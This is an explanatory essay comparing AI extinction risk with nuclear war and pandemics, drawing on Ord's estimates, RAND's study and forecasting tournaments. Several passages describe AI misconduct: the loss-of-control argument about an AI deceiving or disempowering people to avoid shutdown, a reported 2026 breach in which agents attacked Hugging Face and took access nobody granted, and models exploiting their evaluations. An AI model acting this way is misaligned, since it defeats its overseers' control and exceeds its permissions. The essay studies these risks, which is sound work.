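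Some people in the industry think companies cannot solve the problem individually. In July more than 1,000 technology workers, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. After METR's study of Anthropic, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe systems. Governments have not adopted any of these proposals.

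### From losing control to extinction

According to the loss-of-control argument, an AI could be dangerous without hating people. Developers train a system to pursue a goal that differs slightly from the one they intended. The system is capable enough to recognize that people might switch it off or change it, which would prevent it from reaching its goal, so it has a reason to deceive them or take away their power to interfere. If it is much more capable than they are, it succeeds, and they don't get another chance to correct it.

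Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paper clip factories. The example is deliberately silly, but it illustrates how a harmless instruction can be disastrous if a powerful enough system follows it without limit.

The July breach fits part of this pattern. The agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, because it seemed useful for their task. But they could not keep people from stopping them. Russell says that existential fears do not apply to current systems, and that people misusing AI are the greater risk over the next year or two. He worries about the long run, and asks how people could keep power *forever* over entities far more powerful than themselves.

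People could also lose control of AI without any sudden attack. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes an author of the paper "Gradual Disempowerment", who distinguishes a rogue AI that takes over quickly from a slower process that might also end in extinction. In the slower process, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions because each handover benefits them, until people no longer have enough influence to take those decisions back. A pause after an incident would do little to prevent this, since there might be no incident.

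### RAND's attempt to find a way to kill everyone

Most arguments about AI and extinction are vague about how people would die. In 2025 a team at RAND, best known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to work it out. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

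The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. People are too widely scattered, and the weapons could not irradiate all usable farmland. Burning cities would also put less material into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, the team doubted that an AI could cause a launch with present safeguards, but thought this could change if militaries built AI into nuclear decisions.

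The team found pathogens more worrying. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. To get below the forecasting tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. The team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world. It would be harder to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

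The climate scenario was the least expected. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, which ordinary global warming would not do even if an AI accelerated it. An AI would have to get factories to make that much without international monitors stopping it.

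The team found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without human support after society collapsed

Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult. He still thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

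An AI that escaped a test would still have to meet these four requirements before it could cause human extinction. The July agents had gained control of some computers, which is much less than controlling chemical plants, and they depended completely on electricity and hardware that people maintain. But meeting one requirement would make the others easier to meet. For example, an AI that was very good at persuasion could recruit people to run the factories.

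The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND examined the wrong stage. It argues that an AI already in control would not need to hurry. The AI could order some people to kill others, or have a few of them build weapons under a false pretext, and try again whenever a plan failed. If its control is permanent, this is right, and the isolated communities that limit a pandemic would offer less protection. But the objection largely takes for granted that an AI could gain this control against determined resistance, and how it would do so is the difficult question.

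Russell raises another problem with the list of methods. Chimpanzees could not predict how humans might wipe them out, and people may be equally bad at predicting what a superintelligent system would do. His example is a system that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere. The analogy is a good reason not to treat three scenarios as a complete list, but it does not help estimate probability, because it would apply equally well whether the unknown methods were easy, very hard or physically impossible.

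RAND's question also excludes permanent disempowerment, an existential catastrophe that people would survive. Someone can therefore accept RAND's whole analysis and still think AI is the greatest existential danger, if they think disempowerment is easier to bring about than extinction.

### Sceptics

Oren Etzioni, who was more worried about an escaped virus, told Broad and Metz in September 2026 that AI is "very far away" from such dangers. For now, companies can switch off a system that misbehaves. Others distrust the people giving the warnings. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and watched these ideas develop at Oxford, thinks too many people interpret every event through a story they have told for more than a decade. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the arguments science fiction that helps AI companies recruit.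 Sceptics also point out that frightening claims make a product look powerful to investors.

These are good reasons to check a company's claims independently, but they don't show that the claims are false. Advertising is also a poor explanation for some cases, such as that of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought it and its competitors were gambling with people's lives.

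Sceptics have made bad forecasts of their own, and arguments against AI risk that rely on progress stopping can go out of date within months. In July 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argued that language models no longer showed the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023, but METR's measurements soon contradicted this.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to reorganise their work and cautious where mistakes could cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, since an extremely capable system may have little power if nobody gives it access to anything important. In their view, the story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paper clips assumes that people would give a system enormous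 power before it had proved reliable in less important jobs. They favour familiar engineering controls, such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs, along with making society more resilient.

The gap between benchmarks and real work supports their view. When METR published its November results, Kapoor said he was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks. Their view also explains why a sharp rise in task length need not produce an equally sharp rise in danger.

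The July breach is a problem for their argument. Slow adoption by hospitals or banks would not have prevented it, because it started inside the company that built the agents. The agents took access to Hugging Face that nobody had decided to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is least reassuring about AI companies, which are unusually quick to adopt their own products. Even so, the controls they recommend suit this kind of failure, and better monitoring might have caught it sooner.

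### How much a small failure can prove

The incidents of 2026 show that capable AI agents sometimes take harmful actions nobody requested, that the barriers around them can fail, and that their developers may not notice for days. Sceptics could previously dismiss all three as speculation.

They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because similar incidents would probably happen even if people were going to learn to control AI successfully. Early aircraft crashed often, and flying became very safe. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that control of advanced AI will eventually fail for good. They think breaches like those of 2026 had a 90% chance of happening if so, and a 60% chance if control will succeed. The odds change from 1 to 9 to

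(1 / 9) × (0.9 / 0.6) = 1 / 6

so the belief rises from 10% to about 14%. The numbers are invented, but anyone who thinks the breaches should change their mind much more than this has to explain why a controllable technology would not have produced them.

The absence of a disaster proves equally little. Agents with these abilities have existed for a very short time, and even a perfect safety record would not show whether the systems that worry Russell will be safe, because those systems do not exist yet.

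Larger failures could be more informative. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of infected computers and cause billions of dollars in damage. Some experts find this far-fetched. Such an attack would be a long way from extinction, but it would test whether people could stop AI systems spread across millions of machines they did not own. A failure that recurred after developers had understood and fixed it would also be more informative than another first-time breach, because optimists expect people to be able to recover from mistakes.

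## How existential-risk researchers rank the dangers

Past incidents and near-accidents cannot show how likely an existential catastrophe is, so any comparison of AI with nuclear war on that measure has to rely on judgement. The best-known judgements are in Ord's *The Precipice*, which estimates the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a century.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
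|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
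| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

"Other human-made dangers" include permanent dystopias, nanotechnology and microbes brought back from other planets. If all the dangers are independent, Ord's separate estimates combine to a risk of about 18%, close to the total he gives, and AI accounts for about half of it. His figures already assume that humanity will start to take these risks more seriously. If it doesn't, he thinks the total is nearer 1 in 3.

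Ord's numbers cover every kind of existential catastrophe, so his estimate for extinction alone must be lower. People often quote them as chances of extinction, as Leigh does with the 1 in 6 in his lecture for the Australian Treasury, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins do with the AI figure.

Ord meant the figures to show the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could therefore be as low as 1 in 30 and the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 10, which would reverse their order. AI would still rank above nuclear war within this range, because its lowest figure is 11 times nuclear war's highest. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found a factor of three surprisingly precise for this subject, and thought that even the number of zeros might be uncertain.

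### How Ord reached his figures

Ord bases his estimate of total natural risk on humanity's long record of survival. He thinks this record is a less reliable guide to natural pandemics, because travel now spreads disease faster, while medicine and a more widespread population protect people better. He cannot tell how these changes balance out, so he rates the risk from natural pandemics about the same as the other natural risks.

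Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is over 300 times higher than his figure for natural ones because a person can aim to kill everybody, while evolution favours pathogens that spread. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said that little of this risk came from scientists who make known diseases more dangerous to study them, because such a pathogen would still resemble its wild relatives and have great difficulty killing everyone. He was more worried about weapons programmes and cults that want to end humanity.

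The AI figure is the product of two judgements, which Ord explained in the same interview:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI more intelligent than humanity this century) × P(humanity loses control of its future, given such AI)

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Humans, rather than orangutans, control the Earth's future because of their intelligence and their ability to learn and work together. Ord worries that a more intelligent system would take that control from them. The comparison explains why he considers the danger serious, but the 20% figure doesn't follow from it. Someone who accepts the comparison and thinks developers have a 98% chance of keeping control would put the risk at 1 in 100.

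It is also unclear which scenarios the figure covers. Aird lists several possibilities, including an AI that seizes power, an AI that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to obey, and an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant. Ord mainly discusses the first and mentions others, but doesn't say whether the 1 in 10 includes them. Two people could therefore agree on how likely each scenario is and still report different risks from "unaligned AI".

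Ord's estimate for nuclear war is low because he knew of no scientifically established way a war with existing arsenals could kill everyone, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilization. But he treats war between great powers as a "risk factor", something that makes other catastrophes more likely. He estimates that such wars add more than one percentage point to the century's existential risk, over ten times his estimate for nuclear war itself. A war might, for example, end cooperation on AI or revive biological weapons programmes.

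Ord calls the present period "the Precipice" because he thinks humanity cannot survive many centuries at a risk of 1 in 6, and will either lower the risk or perish. The philosopher David Thorstad points out how much depends on that expectation. Suppose each century carries the same risk r, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

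or five centuries' worth when r is 1 in 6. Removing the whole of this century's risk would add v, a single century's worth, whatever r is. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad concludes that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for giving prevention overwhelming importance, unless the danger falls sharply later. Ord expects it to fall, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

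### What Ord has revised

Four years after the book, Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* reviewed the four best-known dangers. He said which way each risk had moved but gave no new numbers, because the changes were small compared with the coarse rounding of his estimates.

The estimated risk from climate change had fallen for two reasons. Emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios, partly because people had acted. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The narrower range showed that the worst cases had always been less likely than people feared, though it didn't reduce the actual danger. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Precipice Revisited* replied that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than before, which could cancel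 some of the improvement.

Nuclear risk had risen because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, New START was going to expire, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for nuclear arms reduction work, had withdrawn. Ord expected stockpiles to grow, perhaps greatly. That would weaken his main reason for a low estimate of the risk, which he had based on the arsenals of the time.

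He called the changes in pandemic risk mixed. Scientists had produced several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, while the fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four. Better air filtration and sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could help against new pathogens. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and language models might enable more people to cause one.

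The picture for AI was also mixed. The leading systems of 2020 learned to win games and pursued that goal against any opponent. The language models that replaced them imitated human writing, so they had absorbed a great deal about human values and did not inherently pursue goals. Ord thought their abilities might level off near those of the people they imitated. He counted a commercial race among the world's largest companies as a danger, and the rapid growth of government interest as a help to safety.

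Part of that reassurance no longer held by November 2025. In the interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord said developers were again training models through trial and reward, which helped the models pass human levels in mathematics and programming and made them behave more like agents. Some models reasoned about how their examiners would judge them and tried to exploit the assessment. Ord considered the case for AI risk less speculative than in 2020, though still disputed among experts.

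His view of when advanced AI will arrive may also have raised the figure. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves about a 10% chance that such AI takes longer than a century. If the 50% in his old calculation became 90% and the 20% stayed the same, the risk from AI would be 18%, and the total in his table would be about 25%. Ord has not published this calculation. His essay and his old calculation also use different thresholds for advanced AI, and he may have changed his mind about the 20%.

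### The 2008 survey

The closest earlier equivalent to Ord's table is the survey from the 2008 Oxford conference, the source of several of the pandemic estimates above. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which held the conference, published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

| Danger | Kills at least a billion by 2100 | Causes extinction by 2100 |
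|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | not asked | 19% |

The survey's total is similar to Ord's, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that most of the risk in both comes from emerging or future technology. The estimates behind the totals differ much more. The survey's participants thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, while Ord thinks it is a hundred times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. For engineered pandemics, the survey's estimate is twice that for nuclear war, and Ord's is 33 times. The difference in definitions probably doesn't explain this gap, because Ord also counts permanent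 collapse, which nuclear war seems more likely to cause than extinction, and that should make his ratios smaller.

The agreement on the total is also weak evidence that the figure is right, because Ord worked at the institute that ran the conference. Aird observed that later estimates might resemble the survey's because both are about right, or because people anchored on earlier numbers.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised caution about their own results. They excluded blank answers, but some participants may have left a question blank because they thought the chance was zero. Excluding those answers would raise the published medians.

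The survey's ranking of nanotechnology is a reason to treat all such lists with caution. Participants rated weapons made by molecular machines as likely as AI to cause extinction, and more likely to kill a billion people. Few specialists now put these weapons first, and Ord gives nanotechnology only part of the 1 in 50 risk he assigns to "other" dangers. Nobody has refuted the fear, but attention moved to AI as AI systems improved, which is a sensible response to evidence about which technology is arriving sooner. Still, specialists in 2008 could not tell which of their two leading dangers would soon look remote.

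ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) reach a more cautious conclusion than either ranking. They consider extinction from natural causes extremely unlikely, based on fairly robust data, but find human-made dangers far more uncertain. In their view, nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage could do enough harm to justify strong efforts to prevent them, but it is unclear whether any of them could plausibly end the species. They still argue for dealing with these dangers because a civilization that avoids them will have more resources, better institutions and more practice at cooperation when it meets something worse.

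### Do the pandemic and AI figures have enough support?

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Thorstad has criticised Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high. The pandemic figure matters more because it is over thirty times larger. It also exceeds the highest of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates, the 2% from the 2008 survey.

One way to examine it is to list what extinction by an engineered disease would require:

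1. A pathogen that can kill practically everyone is biologically possible.
2. Scientists learn enough to make one this century.
3. Someone who wants to kill everyone manages to make and release it.
4. Quarantine and other public measures fail everywhere.
5. Doctors fail to find a treatment or vaccine in time.

If each step has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the combined chance is 1 in 32, very close to Ord's figure. If each has a 20% chance, it is about 1 in 3,100. The third step looks especially hard. A group would have to test an unfamiliar organism on many people in many climates without anyone noticing, and a government able to do this would have little reason to want a weapon that kills its own population.

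Ord's defenders can answer that a century allows many attempts, and that a group able to complete the third step might also know how to defeat the fourth and fifth. A collapse without extinction would also count towards his figure, and would require fewer deaths. Mirror bacteria might need less testing than an ordinary weapon, since much of the feared danger comes from their reversed molecules rather than from fine adjustments. These replies make 1 in 30 possible, but they don't show that it is a better estimate than 1 in 3,000. Ord's uncertainty range of a factor of three is too narrow for an estimate with so little evidence.

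The AI figure has even less evidence to support it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, argues that governments should not base decisions on such forecasts. There are no similar past cases and no established theory from which to calculate the probability of extinction caused by AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement.

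This is a strong objection to treating 10% as a measurement but a weaker one to estimating at all, because a government that spends nothing on a danger is in effect treating its chance as very small. The essay's argument supports policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities, such as monitoring AI agents closely enough to notice a breach while it is still happening.

### Estimates a million times lower

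Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Ord's figures are too high by many orders of magnitude. He puts the chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion a year. Over a century that is about 1 in 1.7 billion, which is about 1.7 million times lower than Ord's 1 in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe. He gives about 2 in 100 trillion a year for asteroids and comets.

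Grilo also doubts that human extinction would be permanent in the sense that matters. He assumes that after a disaster like the one that killed the dinosaurs, another intelligent species would take 132 million years to evolve on average, and that the Earth will stay habitable for a billion years. The chance that none appears in time is

e^(−1,000 / 132) ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. Greaves would accept that an equally intelligent and sentient successor could make our extinction less of a catastrophe. But intelligence capable of building a civilization has evolved only once that we know of, so nobody can say whether the average wait would be 132 million years or a hundred times longer.

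Very low estimates are also credible only if the method that produced them is very unlikely to be wrong. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that Grilo's approach to nuclear war is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a century, that possibility alone adds a risk of one in a billion a century, more than his entire estimate. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this argument in 2010 about calculations of the danger from particle colliders.

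titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why past deaths are a poor guide here. A statistical trend drawn from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe present systems and not the ones people fear. The same problem affects any curve that runs from ordinary wars or terrorist attacks to the death of everybody. Grilo's figures are useful mainly as evidence of how far a careful person can get from Ord by starting with the historical record. Even so, his nuclear risk is about 270 times his risk from asteroids and comets, so on his numbers too a human-made danger outranks a natural one.

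There is also a statistical reason to expect the top entry on any such list to be too high. When people rank many uncertain estimates, the ones that come first tend to be those they overestimated, an effect that James Smith and Robert Winkler named the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. The usual correction moves each estimate towards the average:

corrected = average + w × (estimate − average), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

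Here the estimates are in powers of ten, s is how much the true risks vary, and e is the typical size of the errors. Suppose the average danger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and true risks typically vary by a factor of ten (s = 1). If Ord's estimates are typically off by a factor of about three, e is about 0.5 and w is 0.8. His 1 in 10 estimate for AI then shrinks to about 1 in 63, and AI still ranks well above nuclear war.

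If the errors are a factor of 100 for AI and ten for nuclear war, the middle estimates become 1 in 16,000 for AI and 1 in 10,000 for nuclear war, making nuclear war the larger risk. But the average matters more for decisions than the middle estimate, and it gives more weight to the chance that a risk is large. By the average, AI is again the larger risk, at 1 in 1,900 against 1 in 2,700. These inputs are invented, but they show that the correction could range from modest to enormous, and that being more uncertain about AI doesn't necessarily rank it below nuclear war.

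### A small field and its methods

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the field that produces these rankings. They argue that its most influential approach combines the study of extinction with moral views that few people hold, including transhumanism, the belief that humanity should use technology to overcome its biological limits. They also say it sorts risks into arbitrary categories and neglects established methods of risk assessment, which consider how vulnerable and exposed people are as well as the hazards themselves. They want a more diverse field and more democratic control over its policy advice, partly because the fear of extinction could be used to justify extreme measures such as pre-emptive war.

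The complaint about categories applies to Ord's table, which has no separate line for great-power war. Ord puts the risk from such a war at more than one percentage point, which would rank it above climate change and nuclear war. He doesn't list it separately because much of its effect is already in the AI and pandemic figures, and doing so would count the same risk twice. This is reasonable, but it makes war look much less important than Ord thinks it is.

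The complaint about values applies less to the probability estimates, since whether a disease would kill everyone doesn't depend on anybody's view of transhumanism. But values do affect which futures count as a "loss of potential" and who joins the field. People who already worry about AI are more likely to spend their careers studying it, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than it seems.

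In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox (2020) found no single best method, since some are more rigorous and others are cheaper or easier to explain. They also found that researchers often repeated claims from poor applications of a method when better ones existed. The two rankings above rest on an informal survey and one person's considered opinion, which are among the easiest methods to carry out and the hardest for anyone else to check. A fault tree breaks a disaster into separate failures, so a critic can at least dispute each step. In structured elicitation, several experts estimate a risk separately, compare reasons and then revise their answers.

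### If the AI figure is too high

Nobody can verify Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI, so the calculation below tests how much his ranking depends on it. Some informed estimates are ten or a hundred times lower. One member of the AI governance community, who did not meaningfully disagree with any of Ord's other estimates, put the risk from AI at 0.1% to 1%. The calculation uses Ord's values for the other dangers unless the table gives a different one, and it assumes that the dangers are independent.

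| AI | Engineered pandemics | Total risk | Order of the main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 | 17.8% | AI first, at 100 times nuclear war |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 30 | 9.6% | Engineered pandemics first, AI at 10 times nuclear war |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 30 | 8.8% | Engineered pandemics first, AI level with nuclear war |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 5.7% | AI and nuclear war level, engineered pandemics below |

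If the estimated risk from AI is ten times lower, AI ranks below engineered pandemics but still above nuclear war. If it is a hundred times lower, AI no longer ranks above nuclear war. New technologies as a group still rank above it, unless the estimate for engineered pandemics is also much lower. Human-made dangers outrank natural ones in every row, and would do so even if the AI risk were zero.

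The total changes less than the ranking because it includes "unforeseen" and "other" human-made dangers, which account for about 5.3 of the 5.7 percentage points in the last row. That should make people trust the total less. Aird was surprised that Ord rated these two groups 33 and 20 times as high as nuclear war. There is a case for including some estimate of such dangers, since people in 1920 could not have listed nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. But no observation could show that the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe is 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 300.

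The comparison with war also depends on whether indirect effects count. An AI risk of 1 in 100 would be ten times the direct risk from nuclear war but no higher than the risk Ord attributes to great-power war as a whole. If the AI risk were lower, some of that war risk would be lower too, because a war could lead to catastrophe by making people careless with AI.

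## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys

Ord's ranking is one person's judgement, and the 2008 medians came from people at a single conference. A forecasting tournament gathers more people, gives them all the same definitions, and rewards accuracy and good arguments. The largest on existential risk is still the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

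### Scoring forecasts that outlive the forecaster

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers next merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue, and finally let each team read another team's arguments. Each team wrote a shared document with the best case for its median forecast and for plausible higher and lower ones. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

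The organisers could check forecasts about 2024 after two years, but most participants will be dead before forecasts about 2100 can be checked, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for distant ones.

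For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. Participants scored higher the closer these predictions were to those groups' actual forecasts. The organisers hoped that if everybody expected the others to think carefully, the best way to predict their answers would be to look for the truth.

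People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. The top five AI experts put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. According to Hadshar, good reciprocal scores seem to correlate with accuracy on short-run questions. But superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may only reflect familiarity with each other's views.

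### The ranking changes with the threshold

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, taken from the institute's own accounts of the results. As before, a catastrophe means the death of 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
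| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The experts ranked AI above nuclear weapons as a risk for both catastrophe and extinction. The superforecasters, who have the best record of short-run forecasting, also ranked AI higher for extinction, but they ranked nuclear weapons higher for catastrophe.

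Each figure in the experts' columns comes from specialists in that danger, so comparing the figures can give a ranking that the experts as a group did not endorse. Thirty AI specialists supplied the 12% for AI, and 13 nuclear specialists supplied the 8% for nuclear weapons. Only seven specialists in biological risk answered the questions about pathogens. They did so in a separate survey after the tournament, because the organisers feared that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas. The biological specialists' 1% for extinction from an engineered pathogen is higher than the nuclear specialists' 0.55% for extinction from nuclear weapons, but Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the experts as a group ranked biological risks below both AI and nuclear weapons.

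The ranking also depends on the date. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030 (0.001% against 0.0001%), but that AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050. Even the experts thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030, at 1% against 0.35%.

Dividing the extinction forecasts by the catastrophe forecasts, as with the 2008 pandemic estimates, roughly gives the chance that a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone.

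| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 2% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 33% |

The two groups disagree mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. Their estimates of the probability of a nuclear catastrophe differ only by a factor of two, but they disagree more about whether anyone would survive one. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the disagreement about survival comes from different views of nuclear winter. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

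The superforecasters' ranking also differs from Ord's, as do the ratios between their estimates, although Hadshar writes that they agree with him on the ratios. Ord rates the risk from AI 100 times as high as the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters rate it five times as high. Ord puts engineered pandemics far above nuclear war, but the superforecasters rate nuclear war seven times as high as engineered pandemics. As with the 2008 survey, the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain these gaps.

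Their forecasts of extinction from each listed cause add up to about 0.5%, half of the 1% they gave for all causes combined. Medians need not add up exactly, but a gap this large suggests that many participants either had unlisted dangers in mind or didn't compare their answers.

### Four months without agreement

The organisers hoped the two sides would persuade each other. Karger et al. (2023) report in *Forecasting existential risks*, the full report on the tournament, that views converged very little after participants had exchanged millions of words. They call this the most puzzling scientific result.

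The format was partly to blame. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, several participants recall written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous users. One often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the argument by then. Another wanted to arrange calls to understand people's assumptions. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so many had left before the mixed teams could help much.

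In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) propose a less flattering explanation. People have a reason to take opposing evidence seriously if they expect to find out soon whether they were right, but when the answer is decades away, they can look for evidence that supports what they already think. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

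But the sides may also have had little evidence to show each other. The participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 questions about the nearer future. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and about whether to reason from how an advanced AI might behave or from the fact that predicted disasters rarely happen. More months of debate would not have produced data on either point.

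The dispute was partly about timing. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked what the risk would be if artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as cheap AI that could do any human job, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. The experts' median was originally about nine times the superforecasters', but it was little more than twice as high when both groups assumed the technology would arrive by 2070 and estimated the risk up to 2200.

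The institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Hadshar and her colleagues report that the worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. One was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm, including great unhappiness as well as deaths, in the next thousand years. One group put the chance at 30% and the other at 40%.

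### What the first answers showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and AI experts 8.6%. Both groups had also forecast AI results on three tests, one each in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcome a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%.

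The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had predicted and a sixtieth of what experts had.

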